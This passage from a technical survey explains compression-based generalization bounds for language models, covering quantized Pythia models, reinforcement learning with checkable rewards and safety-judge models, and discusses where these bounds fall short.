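Finzi and colleagues tested the theorem on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data, at 4 bits per parameter. The loss variation fell with the number of parameters N roughly as 0.27 + 8337/N^0.54. Since this never drops below 0.27, the second term in the example should be at least 0.09. The increase in loss from quantization also shrank as the models grew. But the two largest terms depend only on c and V, so they stay the same at a fixed number of bits. The measured decrease in the gap is therefore only a fraction of a nat.

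Those terms shrink only if the description grows more slowly than the training text. To argue that it does, Finzi and colleagues imagine a sender and a receiver who start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes each token with the current model, using a code length equal to the model's loss on that token, and both then train their models on the token. At the end, the receiver has the whole text and the trained model. Someone who already had the trained model could encode the text with a code length equal to its total loss on the text. The difference between the two total code lengths estimates how much information the trained model contains.

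If the part of the loss that depends on the number of tokens D falls like 1/D^0.37, this estimate grows like D^0.63. With ten times as much text, the model then contains about 4.3 times as much information, and c falls to 43% of its previous value. The total gap would shrink only to about 65% of its previous value, because the smoothing term √(2c) dominates for large models.

This second argument is less secure than the first. The length of the text when encoded with the trained model is only an upper limit on the length of its shortest description given that model, so subtracting it could underestimate the information in the model itself. The method also produces no compressed file. For the Pythia models it gives worse bounds than quantization does, and the researchers expect it to become better only somewhere between 20 and 30 billion parameters.

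### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

Developers often train language models further by rewarding correct answers to problems whose answers a program can check. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) bound the resulting accuracy on new problems. The examples are independent prompts. The model samples its answers, so the bound also has to account for the randomness in them.

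To separate this randomness from the model, they divide each token's score by the sampling temperature, add independent noise from a Gumbel distribution, and choose the token with the highest total. This produces the same probabilities as sampling from softmax. The answer is now a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the model's weights, and the noise has the same distribution for every model. Hoeffding's inequality and the weighted union bound apply first to the prompts and then to the noise. With n answers per prompt, the gap is at most 1 + 1/√n times the usual bound. They used 64 answers per prompt, so this factor is 1.125.

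They started from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and trained a teacher with LoRA and reinforcement learning. They then trained a much more compressible student to imitate it, with the teacher scoring each token of the student's own answers, and rounded the student's changes to five levels. The bound depends only on the student's description, so the teacher can be as complex as necessary.

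The tests covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge and translating questions into database queries, each with about 440,000 to 2.5 million training problems. Students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. For the three smaller datasets, a penalty of 7 to 8 points for generalizing to new prompts corresponds to a description of about a kilobyte. Some rewards also required a strict answer format, so part of the improvement over the original model may come from learning that format.

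### Language models as judges

Lamb and colleagues studied models that judge whether another model's response to a prompt is safe. They adapted five existing judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to four collections of labeled responses. Their most compact method trains one to four numbers per layer.

With so few numbers, details of the file format matter. For a judge with 32 layers, storing one 2-bit number per layer takes 64 bits, and a separate 16-bit scale for each layer adds 512. Sharing one scale across all layers reduces the total from 576 bits to 80. With 792 examples, this lowers the weighted bound's gap term from 0.50 to 0.19. Lamb and colleagues use a tighter PAC-Bayes inequality and include a few more bits in the description.

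The ranges in the table cover the five judges. Egida is a collection of attempts to make models produce unsafe responses, while BeaverTails contains more ordinary questions and answers.

| Dataset | Examples | Bound on error rate | Test error | Test error with ordinary LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

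On BeaverTails, the bounds are close to the measured errors. Ordinary LoRA makes fewer errors on both datasets, but its descriptions are so long that all its bounds are vacuous.

### Compressed models and held-out tests

These results cover only the compressed model. This was a serious limitation for the SubLoRA models, which have little practical use, but it matters less for quantized models, since people do run LLaMA2 with 2 bits per weight. To extend a guarantee to the original model, we would have to bound how much worse it could do than the compressed model on new data. We could do this with fresh data, but we could instead use that data to test the original directly.

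Critics can also point out that a held-out test gives a much better estimate. For a single model chosen in advance, the bound does not depend on the model's description length. Zhu and colleagues show this for problems from a new source. With 4,096 labeled problems and 64 answers to each, the gap at δ = 0.05 is about 2.4 percentage points. A held-out set of documents also covers new passages, which the token bounds do not.

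Lamb and colleagues answer that labeled safety data can be scarce, and that compression bounds let a developer use all of it for training. When they set aside only a tiny share of the data for testing, the compression bound was tighter than the held-out bound by up to 0.27. But avoiding a held-out set is a small advantage in practice, because the held-out bound was tighter once they reserved about 10% of the examples on the two smallest datasets, or about 1% on a dataset of 29,000.

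### Truthfulness and new distributions

None of these bounds shows that a language model is truthful. If a false belief is common in the training text, a model that repeats it can have a lower loss than one that corrects it. A better bound on this loss also does not mean a more useful assistant. In the second paper by Lotfi and colleagues, the versions of LLaMA2 trained for conversation had worse bounds than the originals because dialogue training made them worse at predicting ordinary text.

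The bounds for judges and for checkable problems concern something closer to the intended task, but they hold only for the distribution that supplied the examples. Lamb and colleagues note that a new generator, system prompt or mix of user prompts requires a new calculation. The data may include attack attempts, as in Egida, but the guarantee no longer applies if attackers change their methods in response to the judge.

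### Certifying without explaining

A compression bound can certify that a model generalizes without explaining why training found a model that compresses well. Finzi and colleagues estimate a model's information from the shape of its training curve, but they acknowledge that they do not know why the curve has that shape.

In the second paper, Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on number sequences produced by short formulas and on random sequences, then rounded the weights to fewer and fewer distinct values. The models lost the ability to reproduce the random sequences much sooner. This suggests that regular patterns need less precise weights than memorized facts do, though it does not show why training finds the patterns.

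The bounds can also rank models in the wrong order. Lamb and colleagues find that shorter descriptions almost always go with tighter bounds, partly because the formula for the bound includes the description length. On BeaverTails, ordinary LoRA needed between 0.8 and 28 million bits, yet it had a test error 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points lower than the most compact method.
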